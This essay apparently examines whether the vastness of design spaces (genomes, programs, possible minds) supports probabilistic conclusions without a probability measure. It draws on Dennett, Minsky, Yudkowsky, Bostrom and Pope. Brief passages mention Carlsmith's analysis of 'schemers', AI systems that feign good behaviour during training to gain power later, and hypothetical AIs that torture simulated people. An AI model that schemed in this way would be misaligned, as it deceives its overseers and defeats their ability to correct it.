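# What the size of a design space implies without a probability measure

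## What an argument from the size of a design space says

A design space is the set of all designs of some kind, such as all DNA sequences of a given length or all computer programs up to a given size. Most of the design spaces that people argue about are enormous, and writers on evolution, possible minds and artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn large conclusions from their size. Creationists have argued that life needed a designer because there are so many possible proteins. Some writers on AI have argued that a future system will probably have a goal its makers did not intend, because there are so many possible goals. These conclusions also depend on things other than the number of designs, which often supports them less than it seems to.

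The spaces get so large because choices multiply. A DNA sequence has one of four chemical letters at each position, so there are 16 sequences of two letters, 64 of three, and 4ⁿ of n. There are more than 10⁸⁰ sequences of 133 letters, which is short for a gene. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used roughly the same figure in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) as an estimate of the number of particles in the observable universe.

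### The argument and its missing premise

In its general form the argument has three steps:

1. The design space is enormous.
2. The target region, meaning the designs that have the property in question (viable organisms, say, or AI systems with acceptable goals), is a very small part of it.
3. So the actual design will probably miss the target.

*Counting Arguments and AI* (SE Gyges, 2026) traces nearly the same steps in creationist writing. Creationists count the possible states of a protein or a genome, argue that almost none of them function, and conclude that nothing could find the working ones at random. Gyges then finds the pattern again in claims about optimization, machine learning and AI risk. The essay is a polemic, and resembling a creationist argument doesn't make an argument wrong. But the resemblance in form is real, and biology is a good place to see where arguments of this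 form go wrong.

A design that misses a small target falls in the larger remainder of the space, so the argument can also start from that remainder. A writer observes that most designs have some property and concludes that the actual design will have it too. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope, 2024) criticizes this version, in which someone infers that neural networks are likely to have a property because there are "more" networks with it.

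Steps 1 and 2 describe a set of designs but not how designs are produced. Step 3 is about the production of one particular design, so the argument needs a further premise about the process that produces designs. The simplest candidate is that the process is equally likely to produce every design in the space. That premise is sufficient but much stronger than necessary. Suppose the target region holds a fraction f of all designs, and the process lands there k times as often as a uniform random draw from the whole space would. The chance of hitting the target is then k × f, and the argument holds as long as k is much smaller than 1/f.

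If f is one in 10⁸⁰, a process needs a bias of nearly 10⁸⁰ to have a decent chance of success. Biases of that size are quite ordinary, and anyone who assembles cars has one. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, uses this example to show what the basic argument leaves out. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but it doesn't follow that cars are very hard to build. Carlsmith concludes that the argument needs an additional claim about why the builders' power to select will fall short.

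Protein folding is a similar case to car making, but without a designer who knows the goal. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually has to fold into a particular shape before it can work. *How Evolution Designs Living Matter*, a set of physics lecture slides from Oxford, presents a 1968 puzzle named after Cyrus Levinthal. A chain of 150 amino acids, with about ten possible angles at each link, has about 10¹⁵⁰ possible states. Trying a trillion states every second would take some 10¹³⁸ seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet many proteins fold within seconds. The slides explain that the search is not random. Physical forces make some partly folded shapes more stable than others and so push the chain towards its final form. The chain never visits the vast majority of the possible states.

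The argument can still be useful, because the missing premise is sometimes true, or close enough. Dennett, for instance, imagines a library of every possible book and says, correctly, that a visitor who lands there at random would have practically no chance of ever finding a grammatical sentence. His claim explicitly assumes that the visitor lands at random.

### Counts, measures and processes

It helps to keep apart several notions that the word "most" tends to blur.

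A *count* is the number of designs in a set. Counts work well for finite spaces and badly for infinite ones. The left half of a square contains infinitely many points, and so does the whole square, and in the mathematician's sense the two infinities are equal. To say that the half is smaller, one has to compare areas. Carlsmith notes this difficulty for AI goals, since the set of all possible goals seems to be infinite. (The possible settings of a neural network on a real computer are finite in number, so there a literal count is available.)

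A *measure* is a rule that assigns sizes to subsets of a space so that the size of a whole is the sum of the sizes of its separate parts. Length, area and mass are measures, and so is counting, which gives each design a size of 1.

A *probability measure* is a measure whose total is 1 and whose value for each subset is read as the chance that a selected design falls in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the standard axioms, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. Roughly, no probability is negative, the whole space has probability 1, and the probabilities of non-overlapping sets add up. A fair die satisfies these axioms, with probability 1/6 for each face and therefore 1/2 for an even number. So does a loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each of the other faces a tenth of the time, but its probability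 of an even number is 7/10. The axioms let us derive some probabilities from others, but apart from trivial cases, they don't supply the probabilities to start from.

The encyclopedia entry makes another point that bears directly on step 3. Areas divided by the total area satisfy all of Kolmogorov's axioms, but nobody thinks this makes them probabilities. A lake may cover 2% of a country, but that doesn't mean there is a 2% chance that the next house in the country will be built on the lake. Likewise, "One design in 10⁸⁰ is viable" gives a share of the space, and that share becomes a chance only when something selects designs in proportion to it.

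A *uniform measure* gives equal weight to equal counts or volumes under a chosen description of the space, so different descriptions can give different uniform measures. For example, one can give equal weight to each of the eight strings of three binary digits, or group the strings by how many 1s they contain (none, one, two or three) and give equal weight to each of the four groups. Both measures are uniform under their own description, but the string 111 has a weight of 1/8 under the first and 1/4 under the second. In biology, equal weight on genetic sequences can likewise mean unequal weight on the physical forms they produce. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, modelled mutation in populations where many different sequences produce the same form. Most of the sequences produced one of a few forms, so random mutations produced some forms far more often than others.

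A *sampling process* is whatever produces actual designs from the space, such as mutation with natural selection, engineering, or the training of a neural network. The starting point, the permitted changes and their probabilities, and the stopping rule together determine a probability measure, which gives the chance that the process ends in each part of the space. Step 3 is about this measure. Steps 1 and 2 use a different one, usually a uniform measure that the author obtained by counting, and the missing premise has to connect the two.

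### Three processes on eight strings

The eight three-digit binary strings, 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, form a design space small enough to check by hand. Suppose the target region contains only 111. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) explains that binary strings form a hypercube in which neighbours differ in a single digit. With three digits, this is an ordinary cube with a string at each corner, and the shortest path from 000 to 111 follows three edges.

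Suppose three processes each produce a string. A *uniform draw* sets each digit by a fair coin toss, so its chance of producing 111 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A *climbing process* starts at 000 and changes one 0 at a time to a 1 until none are left. It can do this in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, all of which end at 111. A *one-flip process* also starts at 000 but stops after changing one digit, so it can end at 100, 010 or 001 but never at 111.

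| Process | Where it can end | Chance of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | any of the eight strings, with equal chances | 1/8 |
| Climbing process | 111 only | 1 |
| One-flip process | 100, 010 or 001 | 0 |

All three rows have the same space, target and count (one string in eight), but the probabilities are 1/8, 1 and 0.

The same pattern holds in a larger space. With a thousand digits there are about 10³⁰¹ strings, and the uniform draw will almost certainly not produce the one with all 1s. The climbing process reaches it in exactly a thousand moves. The process also works without information about where the 0s are, if it flips the digit at a random position and keeps the change only if it increases the number of 1s. On average this takes 5.5 attempts with three digits and about 7,500 with a thousand.

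The climbing process is a small example of what biologists call an adaptive walk, in which every step goes to a neighbouring sequence with higher fitness (roughly, success at surviving and reproducing). Here the fitness is the number of 1s. Srivastava and colleagues define the *reachability* of a sequence as the probability that an adaptive walk arrives at it from stated starting conditions. Those conditions matter. Suppose instead that the fitness is 0 for 000, 2 for each string with a single 1, 1 for each string with two 1s, and 3 for 111, which is still the fittest string. A walk from 000 moves to a string with a single 1 and gets stuck there, because every neighbour of that string is less fit. Its chance of reaching 111 is 0. If the walk starts at a random corner of the cube and picks at random among the fitter neighbours at each step, the chance is 1/4. It succeeds if it starts at 111,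 succeeds one time in three if it starts at a string with two 1s, and otherwise fails.

A defender of the original argument could fairly object that the climbing process is rigged, because its rule favours 1s and the target is all 1s. Had the target been 010, the same process would have failed every time. Averaged over all eight possible targets, every process in the table has a 1/8 chance of success, because each process ends at exactly one string and so its chances of hitting the eight targets add up to 1. Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems, which Gyges also discusses, show that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible optimization problems.

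The complaint is correct, but it doesn't rescue the argument, because it moves the assumption of uniformity from the designs to the targets, where it needs just as much support. Gyges replies to the theorems that the problems people want to solve are not drawn at random from all possible problems, and that many of them resemble one another. In evolution the rule and the target are even more closely connected, since selection keeps what survives and reproduces, and viable organisms are those that can survive. The complaint does establish that the climbing process succeeds because its rule fits the target. We have to study a real process to learn whether it has such a fit and how good the fit is.

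### What remains to be settled

Three questions are easy to confuse: what follows from the size of a design space alone, what follows from its size together with a probability measure, and where a justified measure could come from.

Size alone can show, for example, that nobody will ever build and test every design. Once there is a probability measure, the rest is arithmetic, as with the coin tosses above, so most of the disagreement is about where the measure comes from. Here the word "probably" in step 3 can mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three concepts of probability: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical chance that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. An author who has studied the process can make a claim about physical chance. An author who knows nothing about it may still assign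 the designs equal probability, as a degree of confidence, by appeal to the principle of indifference (the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when no reason favours any of them). Even if that is legitimate, it describes the author's information, and the process may strongly favour some designs.

The argument is made mainly about genomes, minds and AI goals. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of how genetic sequences give rise to organisms' traits, notes that many people have inferred from the vast number of sequences that evolution is unlikely to repeat itself, and examines whether strong biases in the available variation could change that conclusion. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) treats "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" as a trick question because two AI designs may have very little in common. Carlsmith examines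 an argument about schemers, which are AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later for goals of their own. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because so many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme.

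## Dennett's libraries and the question of what can be reached

Biologists sometimes ask whether an animal that doesn't exist, such as a bird with horns, is possible. In chapters 5 and 6 of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett uses two enormous design spaces to try to explain what this question means.

Dennett starts with four grades of possibility, each stricter than the one before. A thing is logically possible if we can describe it without contradiction, and physically possible if it also breaks no law of physics. Superman flying faster than light is logically possible but physically impossible. Biological possibility is harder to pin down. A small horse with wings might be able to stay in the air, but mammals have only four limbs, and bats' wings evolved from their arms. Historical possibility depends on what has already happened. Six-limbed mammals may have been possible until four-finned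 fish moved onto land, and may be impossible now.

Merely possible things are also hard to count. The philosopher W. V. Quine made fun of them by asking how many possible fat men are standing in a doorway. The question has no good answer because there is no criterion for when two possible men are the same man. DNA sequences don't have this problem. Two sequences are different if they differ at any position, so we can count the ones that never existed.

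### The two libraries

Dennett takes his library of every possible book, the Library of Babel, from a short story by Jorge Luis Borges. In Dennett's version each book has 500 pages, with 40 lines of 50 characters on each page, or a million characters in all. Each character is one of 100 letters, punctuation marks and blanks, so there are 100^1,000,000 books, or 10^2,000,000. (Borges's own format gives 25^1,312,000 books, as Huber (2017) calculates in *Biological modalities*. That number still has more than 1.8 million digits.) If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe were itself a universe of that size, there would be 10¹⁶⁰ particles in all. It would take 25,000 levels of universes nested in this way to get one particle per book in Dennett's library.

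Dennett introduces two capitalized terms because words like "astronomical" are far too weak for such numbers. *Vast* means very much more than astronomically large, and *Vanishing* describes a correspondingly small fraction. Both are finite. A set can be Vast in number and still be a Vanishing fraction of the library. About 100 million books differ from *Moby Dick* by one character, which is too few to be Vast. But about 10^5,428 books differ from it by 1,000 characters, or two per page, and are still recognizably *Moby Dick*. That number is Vast, yet these books make up a Vanishing fraction of the library.

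The Library of Mendel contains DNA sequences instead of books. Dennett takes the human genome to have 3 × 10⁹ letters, each of them A, C, G or T, so there are 4^(3×10⁹) sequences of that length. This number is roughly a 1 followed by 1.8 billion zeros, and writing it out would fill about 1,800 volumes the size of those in the Library of Babel. According to Dennett, all these sequences are about equally stable chemically, so each is physically possible in the sense that it would last if somebody made it.

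Even this library does not include all possible genomes, and its size depends on which ones one decides to include. Dennett says that he ignores other genetic alphabets, and Huber points out that biologists have since extended the usual four letters to six in the laboratory.

### Counting the gibberish

Dennett says the Vast majority of sequences in the Library of Mendel are gibberish, meaning that they are not recipes for any living thing. He takes the idea from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive.

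This claim compares the number of viable sequences with the number of all sequences, and it is meaningful only given some background assumptions. DNA does nothing without what Dennett calls a reader, the cellular machinery that builds an organism from it. A complete set of dinosaur DNA would not give us a dinosaur, because the dinosaur ovaries that could read it are extinct too. Viability also depends on the environment, since a tiger needs prey and a breathable atmosphere. Dennett therefore assumes a single standard reader and starts from present-day environments.

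Might most sequences make sense to some other reader? Dennett considers the parallel question for books, since we can always imagine a language in which a page of nonsense tells a wonderful story. He answers that real languages have to be compact and regular, so there are far fewer possible languages than texts. That is not quite enough to settle the question. If there are R languages, and at most a fraction f of the texts makes sense in each, then at most a fraction R × f makes sense in any of them. The argument therefore needs R to be much smaller than 1/f, which is very plausible for compact languages and million-character books. For genomes, Dennett says "surely" but gives no measured fraction.

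Even if Dennett is right that nearly all sequences in the library are gibberish, that count gives the chance of gibberish only for a uniform draw. Reproduction can still produce a readable sequence nearly every time. Dennett cites an estimate of about 100 new mutations per genome per generation in mammals, and says that most mutations are neutral. A newborn mammal therefore has a sequence that has probably never existed before, and the sequence usually works.

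A later chapter makes the same contrast with software. The Library of Toshiba contains every string of 0s and 1s up to one megabyte long, and Dennett imagines running them as programs on his old laptop. If we tried strings at random, he says, the laptop would usually do nothing. But actual programs took thousands of hours of design work. Chess programs occupy a Vanishing part of this library, yet Dennett had a few on his laptop that could all beat him.

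### Degrees of accessibility

Dennett proposes to replace the flat notion of biological possibility with one based on travel through the Library of Mendel. On his definition, something is biologically possible if it is an instance of an accessible genome or a feature of what that genome produces. He then asks, "Accessible from where? By what processes?" The definition doesn't determine what is possible until we specify a starting point and a means of travel.

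What can be reached depends heavily on the methods available and the starting point. Breeders could not produce plants that glow in the dark, but genetic engineers made them with genes from fireflies. Five billion years ago there were no plants to put oxygen into the air, and many other things also had to happen before there could be tigers. With hindsight, Dennett says, tigers were possible all along, but distant and extremely improbable. His notion of possibility "joins forces with probability" in this way. We can then ask whether a flying horse is easier to reach than a ten-pound tomato or a flying tree, instead of arguing about whether it is possible in principle.

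The size of a library implies little about the distances within it. No book in the Library of Babel is more than a million single-character changes from any other, because a book has only a million characters. The path from *Moby Dick* to *David Copperfield* is therefore very short compared with the number of books. But a traveller who looked only at the nearby books could hardly tell which way to go. The climbing process on binary strings could find its way because each step in the right direction raised its score.

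Distance between sequences can also differ from distance between organisms. A single change in the DNA may have a large effect on the body, and intermediate forms may be unavailable. In Dennett's invented example, a species can have tusks of 20 or 40 centimetres but not 30, because no genetic recipe produces that length. He also mentions James Murray's mathematical models of coat colour. In these models, development can easily produce a spotted animal with a striped tail but not a striped animal with a spotted tail, a limit that isn't apparent from looking at the animals.

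Dennett doesn't say how to measure accessibility. Huber measures it by edit distance, the smallest total weight of permitted changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The philosopher Marcel Weber (2025), in *Modeling the Biologically Possible*, thinks this misses what biologists mean when they ask whether something can evolve. Ordinary edit distances are the same in both directions, while evolving in one direction can be much easier than evolving in the other. Weber compares this to the canton of Geneva, which France almost surrounds. Someone who leaves Geneva at a random point on its border will probably enter France, but someone who leaves France at a random point on its border will almost never enter Geneva.

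Weber's own account uses models of small RNA molecules, chains that fold into shapes. One shape is near another if random mutations are likely enough to lead to it, and what counts as likely enough depends on the mutation rate, the population size and the time available. With unlimited time and an unlimited population, any RNA shape could evolve from any other. So when biologists call a shape inaccessible in these models, they mean that a real population has too low a probability of reaching it through the evolutionary process being modelled.

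Huber also separates four things that "more possible" might mean: easier to reach, more numerous, reachable in more ways, or more probable. Three-digit binary strings show that these can give different rankings. Starting from 000, strings with exactly one 1 are easier to reach than strings with exactly two, since they take one change instead of two. The groups are equally numerous, with three strings each. There are six shortest routes to the strings with two 1s and three to the strings with one. A uniform draw is equally likely to produce a string from either group, but the one-flip process always ends at a string with one 1. Calling one kind of design "more possible" than another could therefore mean any of four things, only one of which is a claim about probability.

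### The odds that Dennett does state

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Review of Darwin's Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, fairly describes the Library of Mendel as a way to make vivid the vastness of genome space and the paths evolution takes through it. Dennett also repeatedly states odds in these chapters, and in most cases he says how something gets picked, as with the visitor who lands in the Library of Babel at random.

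He discusses near misses in the same way. Your grandparents could have had other children, and those nonexistent aunts and uncles were "more possible" than most people who never lived. Only a few copying errors, or a few differences in how two parents' DNA was shuffled together, separated their genomes from actual ones. Here the probability comes from reproduction, and it is high for these genomes because they are so close to actual ones.

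Dennett writes that once a lineage has moved on, another chance for the near misses is "Vastly improbable, given the Vast size of the space". This is the closest he comes to inferring a probability from a size. His conclusion is usually correct, but the reason is the number of steps needed without help from selection, more than the size of the whole library. Suppose every copy of a genome has exactly one new mutation, equally likely to be any of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes (3 billion positions with three alternatives each). A particular genome one change away then turns up about once in 9 billion copies, so a large population will produce it before long. For a genome 100 changes away, the chance that 100 successive copies make exactly the right changes, in any order, is 100!/(9 × 10⁹)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁸³⁷. Both genomes are in the same library, so its size can't explain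 the difference. If selection favoured each step, the probability of reaching the second genome would be far higher.

His most general statement is that two independent searches in a Vast space have Vanishing odds of picking similar things "unless there is a reason". The exception matters because independence alone doesn't make the odds Vanishing. The searches must also not strongly favor the same designs. Suppose one search ends at design i with probability pᵢ and the other with probability qᵢ. The chance that they end at the same design is the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ over all designs. If both draw uniformly from N designs, this is 1/N. But if one particular design has probability 1/2 in each search, they end at the same design at least a quarter of the time, however large N is.

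Dennett mostly uses this principle backwards, to infer history from similarity, where it is very powerful. If aliens used our numerals 1, 2 and 3, we would conclude that they had been in contact with us, because countless other shapes would serve equally well. The ear bones of mammals correspond to some of the jaw bones of reptiles. Nothing about hearing requires this, so it is good evidence of common descent. Dennett has also heard that the publishers of *Who's Who* add a few bogus people to catch competitors who copy their entries. A matching bogus entry is evidence of copying because practically nobody would independently invent the same person, whereas anyone can discover true facts about a real one.

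Dennett points out that we can narrow the Library of Babel to readable books, then to books about Charles Darwin, then to books about Darwin written entirely in limericks, and still have a Vast number. Adding more descriptions won't narrow the set to the books that actually exist. To explain which books those are, he says, we have to turn to "the historical process that created them" rather than to sizes, and the same goes for organisms.

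### Why aliens might share our arithmetic

One reason for similarity that Dennett accepts comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence. Minsky's Sparseness Principle, as Dennett reports it, is that if two relatively simple processes have similar products, those products are probably identical. Minsky predicts from this that intelligent aliens will have the same arithmetic as we do.

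The prediction grew out of an experiment that Minsky (1985) describes in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, set out to explore all possible computers and their programs by writing them down one by one as Turing machines, which are idealized computers that each follow a finite list of rules. The first few thousand machines showed only a handful of behaviours. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky expects machines that do something similar but not identical to counting to appear only much later in the list.

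He explains this by the shortage of simple rules. There are only about two million strings of 0s and 1s with 20 digits or fewer, against 2^8,000,000 that are one megabyte long. Most large systems of consequences therefore can't be produced by a short set of rules, and a small change in the consequences rarely corresponds to a small change in the rules. Minsky's example is leaving the number 4 out of arithmetic. If 2 + 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and every other sum has to be changed to fit. The result is the old arithmetic with new names for the numbers.

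The space of programs is as hard to search at random as the other libraries. Two searchers who each drew a megabyte-long program uniformly would almost certainly get different programs, both useless. Minsky reaches the opposite conclusion because he assumes that searchers begin with simple programs and so find counting early. Given that order of search, the size of the space supports his prediction that they will find the same thing, because they would have to go through an enormous number of programs before reaching any complicated rival to counting.

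Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" and expects sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can have all kinds of variants. A few thousand machines is also a tiny sample, and another way of writing down programs could put them in a different order. A larger problem is getting from a list of Turing machines to the evolution of a brain. Minsky argues that every evolutionary process has to try combinations of simple parts first because anything else would be hopelessly inefficient, which seems right as a rough tendency. But evolution modifies organisms that already exist, and a short list of rules may be hard for a nervous system to develop. The argument is fairly convincing for counting, since animals that keep track of food or enemies have a use for it. I would not extend it to the rest of an alien's thinking without knowing a good deal about how the alien evolved.

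### Forced moves

Dennett's other reason for similarity comes from chess. A forced move is the only move that avoids disaster. The rules and the laws of physics permit other moves, but any competent player will see that only one will do. If 29 of a player's 30 legal moves lose at once, counting moves suggests a one-in-30 chance of the right move, but a good player makes it almost every time.

According to Dennett, some features of life are forced. Any organism needs a metabolism, because complex molecules break down and need replacing, and a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Eyes are not quite forced, since plants do well without them, but they are so useful to animals that move about in the light that they have evolved independently many times. The number of possible eyeless animals has no bearing on this. Dennett describes such solutions as favoured places in design space that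 many paths can reach from many starting points. Newton's laws of gravitation were one of these places, because somebody else would have found them if Newton had not, whereas nobody else would have written Shakespeare's plays.

A forced move happens only if something can respond to the reason for it. In chess this is the player, and in evolution it is natural selection, which can only work with the variants that arise. A lineage's history may prevent it from evolving eyes, however useful they would be. Dennett compares such restrictions to the QWERTY keyboard, whose designers wanted to stop the keys of early typewriters from jamming. The problem later disappeared, but the layout stayed because so many people had already learned it.

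It can be hard to tell a forced move from a historical accident, or QWERTY. Dennett treats our five fingers as an accident, so he would be surprised to meet aliens with five on each hand. But he adds that five may turn out to be a good number for reasons nobody has yet worked out, in which case the match would be no surprise. This caveat is honest, but it shows a weakness in "unless there is a reason". If we look for the reason only after finding the similarity, the principle is compatible with any result. To make a prediction, we have to identify the reason in advance and show that the process can respond to it.

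This was also missing from Dennett's dispute with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould held that if the history of life ran again with different accidents, the result would look very different. Dennett objected that Gould had no evidence for this, and suggested looking for some in computer simulations of evolving organisms. Mitchell, who worked on such simulations, agreed that evidence was lacking but thought the models of the time were too primitive to supply it.

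## What size alone shows about possible minds

Dennett's libraries hold books, genomes and programs. Other writers have used the same picture for minds, although there is no agreed way to list possible minds. The philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested in 1984 that philosophers should study the structure of the space of possible minds instead of looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known map of the space in 2008. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

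### The human dot

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General* maps possible minds as nested regions in a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much from one another. Around the dot is a region of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than us but would still be people in some sense. A larger region contains the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into. The rest of the sphere includes AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere lies within a still larger space of optimization processes, which also includes natural selection.

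Yudkowsky presents the map to people who ask what AIs will be like. Humans all have the same brain architecture, so it makes sense to ask what humans are like. But "AI" covers nearly everything outside the human dot, and he compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He thinks you may have more in common with a petunia than one AI has with another, since you and the petunia at least both have ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years.

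Phil Goetz, commenting on the essay, agreed that the space is very large but thought the petunia example proved nothing. Nearly every English text contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a Russian play. Goetz has a point, because how close two minds are depends on which features we compare. A petunia is closer to a chess grandmaster in chemistry than a chess computer is, but the computer is closer in its ability to play chess.

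In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes human minds as "a small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. He gives the example of the political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different to us only because we are used to comparing humans with other humans. If their brains lay side by side, you might not be able to tell whose was whose, though Bostrom concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can matter a great deal to how a brain works. He adds that an AI could have stranger motives than an alien. The alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring. An AI need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island.

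### What follows without a probability

To measure the space, Yudkowsky considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits (binary digits) or fewer. There are about 2^(10¹²) such specifications, a 1 followed by about 301 billion zeros. The number of minds must be smaller, because most of the specifications presumably describe nothing that works, like the random programs on Dennett's laptop, and several may describe the same mind.

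The space of possible minds is enormous on most ways of counting. Roman Yampolskiy, who surveyed the space in 2014, treats two minds with the same design as different if they hold different information, as identical twins do. By that rule, a single design with a memory of 100 billion bits could produce up to 2^(10¹¹) minds. These minds would all have the same architecture, so a huge number of minds need not mean much variety.

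Some conclusions require no assumption about how minds are produced. For example, one chess computer proves that something can play good chess without getting tired, which refutes the claim that everything that plays good chess gets tired. Neither conclusion depends on how many other chess players are possible or how common computers are among them.

The size of the space limits what fraction of it anyone can try. Suppose a trillion laboratories had each tested 10²⁰ designs a second since the Big Bang. They would have tested about 4 × 10⁴⁹ by now, so 10⁵⁰ is a generous limit for any real process. The size of the space, 2^(10¹²), has about 301 billion digits, and dividing it by 10⁵⁰ removes only 50 of them, so practically the whole space would remain untried. 10⁵⁰ tests would be enough to check every specification of up to 165 bits, about as much information as 20 characters of text.

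This limit applies equally to evolution, engineering and random search, because it depends only on the number of attempts. So nobody will ever establish a claim about all trillion-bit minds by checking each one. But the limit doesn't restrict how good the tried designs can be. On binary strings of a thousand digits, for example, the climbing process reached the best string after trying only a tiny fraction of the others.

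### Are there really 2^(10¹²) chances?

According to *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, every generalization about all the minds in this set has "two to the trillionth power chances to be falsified", and every claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

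Counting each possible mind as a separate chance for a generalization to fail treats minds as independent trials. They are not, and a generalization can be true of all of them for the same reason. If they were independent, and each of N minds had probability p of being an exception, the generalization would hold for all of them with probability (1 − p)^N. For N = 2^(10¹²), this is practically zero, even if p is only one in 10¹⁰⁰.

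Another commenter on the essay gave the example that none of these minds can solve the halting problem. To solve it, a program would have to determine correctly, for every program, whether that program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Given any candidate, we can write a second program that runs the candidate on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the candidate predicts, so the candidate gets that case wrong. The claim "no program in this set solves the halting problem" is therefore true, even though it has 2^(10¹²) chances to be false.

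The commenter accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning for properties that correspond to a particular bit. Half of all trillion-bit strings have a 1 in the seventeenth place, so the claim that none do is false. A property like humour or kindness depends on the way many parts of a mind work together, and we can't infer how often it occurs from the number of strings.

Suppose we assign each of N possible minds the same probability p of being an exception, without assuming independence. The probability of at least one exception is then at least p and at most N × p, or 1 if that is smaller. If p is 1% and N is 2^(10¹²), this probability could be anything from 1% to 100%. It is 1%, however large N is, if a single underlying fact makes either all of the minds exceptions or none of them.

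The same problem affects claims of existence. The claim that some program in this set solves the halting problem is false, even though the set contains 2^(10¹²) programs. Yudkowsky also writes that the space contains a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property". If a property is consistent with every fact about programs of this size, then some program has it, but somebody has to show that consistency. A coherent-sounding description isn't enough, since a program that solves the halting problem also sounds coherent.

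A commenter on a later Yudkowsky post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), asked how anyone can say that a thing is possible without having already designed it. The commenter pointed out that labelling the axes of a space "humorous" and "conceptual" doesn't tell us what atoms can do. Requiring a design is a little too strict. A convincing recipe would be enough, and as Gyges notes, people sometimes prove that a thing exists without being able to calculate it.

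Some existence proofs work by counting, but they compare two counts. For example, there are fewer binary strings with under a trillion digits than with exactly a trillion, so some trillion-digit strings have no shorter description. To prove in this way that a mind with a certain goal exists, one would need to know that there are fewer minds without that goal than there are minds in the set, and nobody has such a count.

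Bostrom has a better reason for thinking that strange goals are possible. An intelligent agent searches for plans that serve its goal, and the same kind of search could serve any goal. To build a sand-counter, we could take a capable planner and make it rank plans by how many grains of sand it expects to count. This argument outlines how to build such an agent, and it would be just as convincing if the design space were small.

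The sketch supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complex motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions are themselves generalizations about possible minds, and they are quite believable because each comes with a reason.

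### From the dot to a forecast

The areas on the map are not measurements, so the fact that most of the sphere is far from the dot does not show that an AI will probably land far from it. Gyges points out that the posthuman region takes up about half of the diagram, although posthuman minds would be an extremely small part of all possible minds. First Things' *Singin' the Android Blues* quotes a different description of the map by Yudkowsky, in which humans are in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and everything else is minds-in-general. Both versions show which kinds of mind include which others, but neither gives a scale.

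Even if people agreed on how to measure regions of the space of possible minds, a tiny region could still have all the probability. For example, human parents have produced around a hundred billion minds, all within the small region of human minds.

In the discussion under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012), which reopened debate on Yudkowsky's essay, one participant dismissed worries about AIs that torture simulated people because such AIs are a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Another, wedrifid, replied that the odds are "almost entirely unrelated" to the share of mind space that such AIs occupy. Somebody might build one deliberately, or make a small error while trying to build a friendly AI. The second possibility is a particular problem for the argument from size, because the near misses around a good design are also a tiny part of the space,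 yet a developer aiming at that design is quite likely to hit one.

In the same discussion, stcredzero observed that a few tens of thousands of researchers will produce only a limited number of AIs in the near future, however many are possible. These AIs might still be spread over a large region of the design space.

The best-known objection of this kind is Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). It responds to a 2023 podcast in which Yudkowsky called the space of minds very wide and compared humans to cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours. Pope calls this picture "extremely misleading". Pope says that real high-dimensional data almost always cluster on a manifold rather than filling a sphere. The manifold takes up hardly any of the volume, like a tangled thread in a room. Pope expects the same of the powerful minds that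 people could build in the near future, and of those that arise anywhere in universes like ours.

Pope's main reason is that few learning processes work well. Brains and the leading AI systems of the time both learned mostly by predicting their input, with some reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Pope says AI researchers had mostly arrived at this mixture without trying to copy the brain. Pope also cites an experiment that trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers in a network with nearly 30 million. The available training data are mostly human text, which should make AIs more like humans than the learning process alone would.

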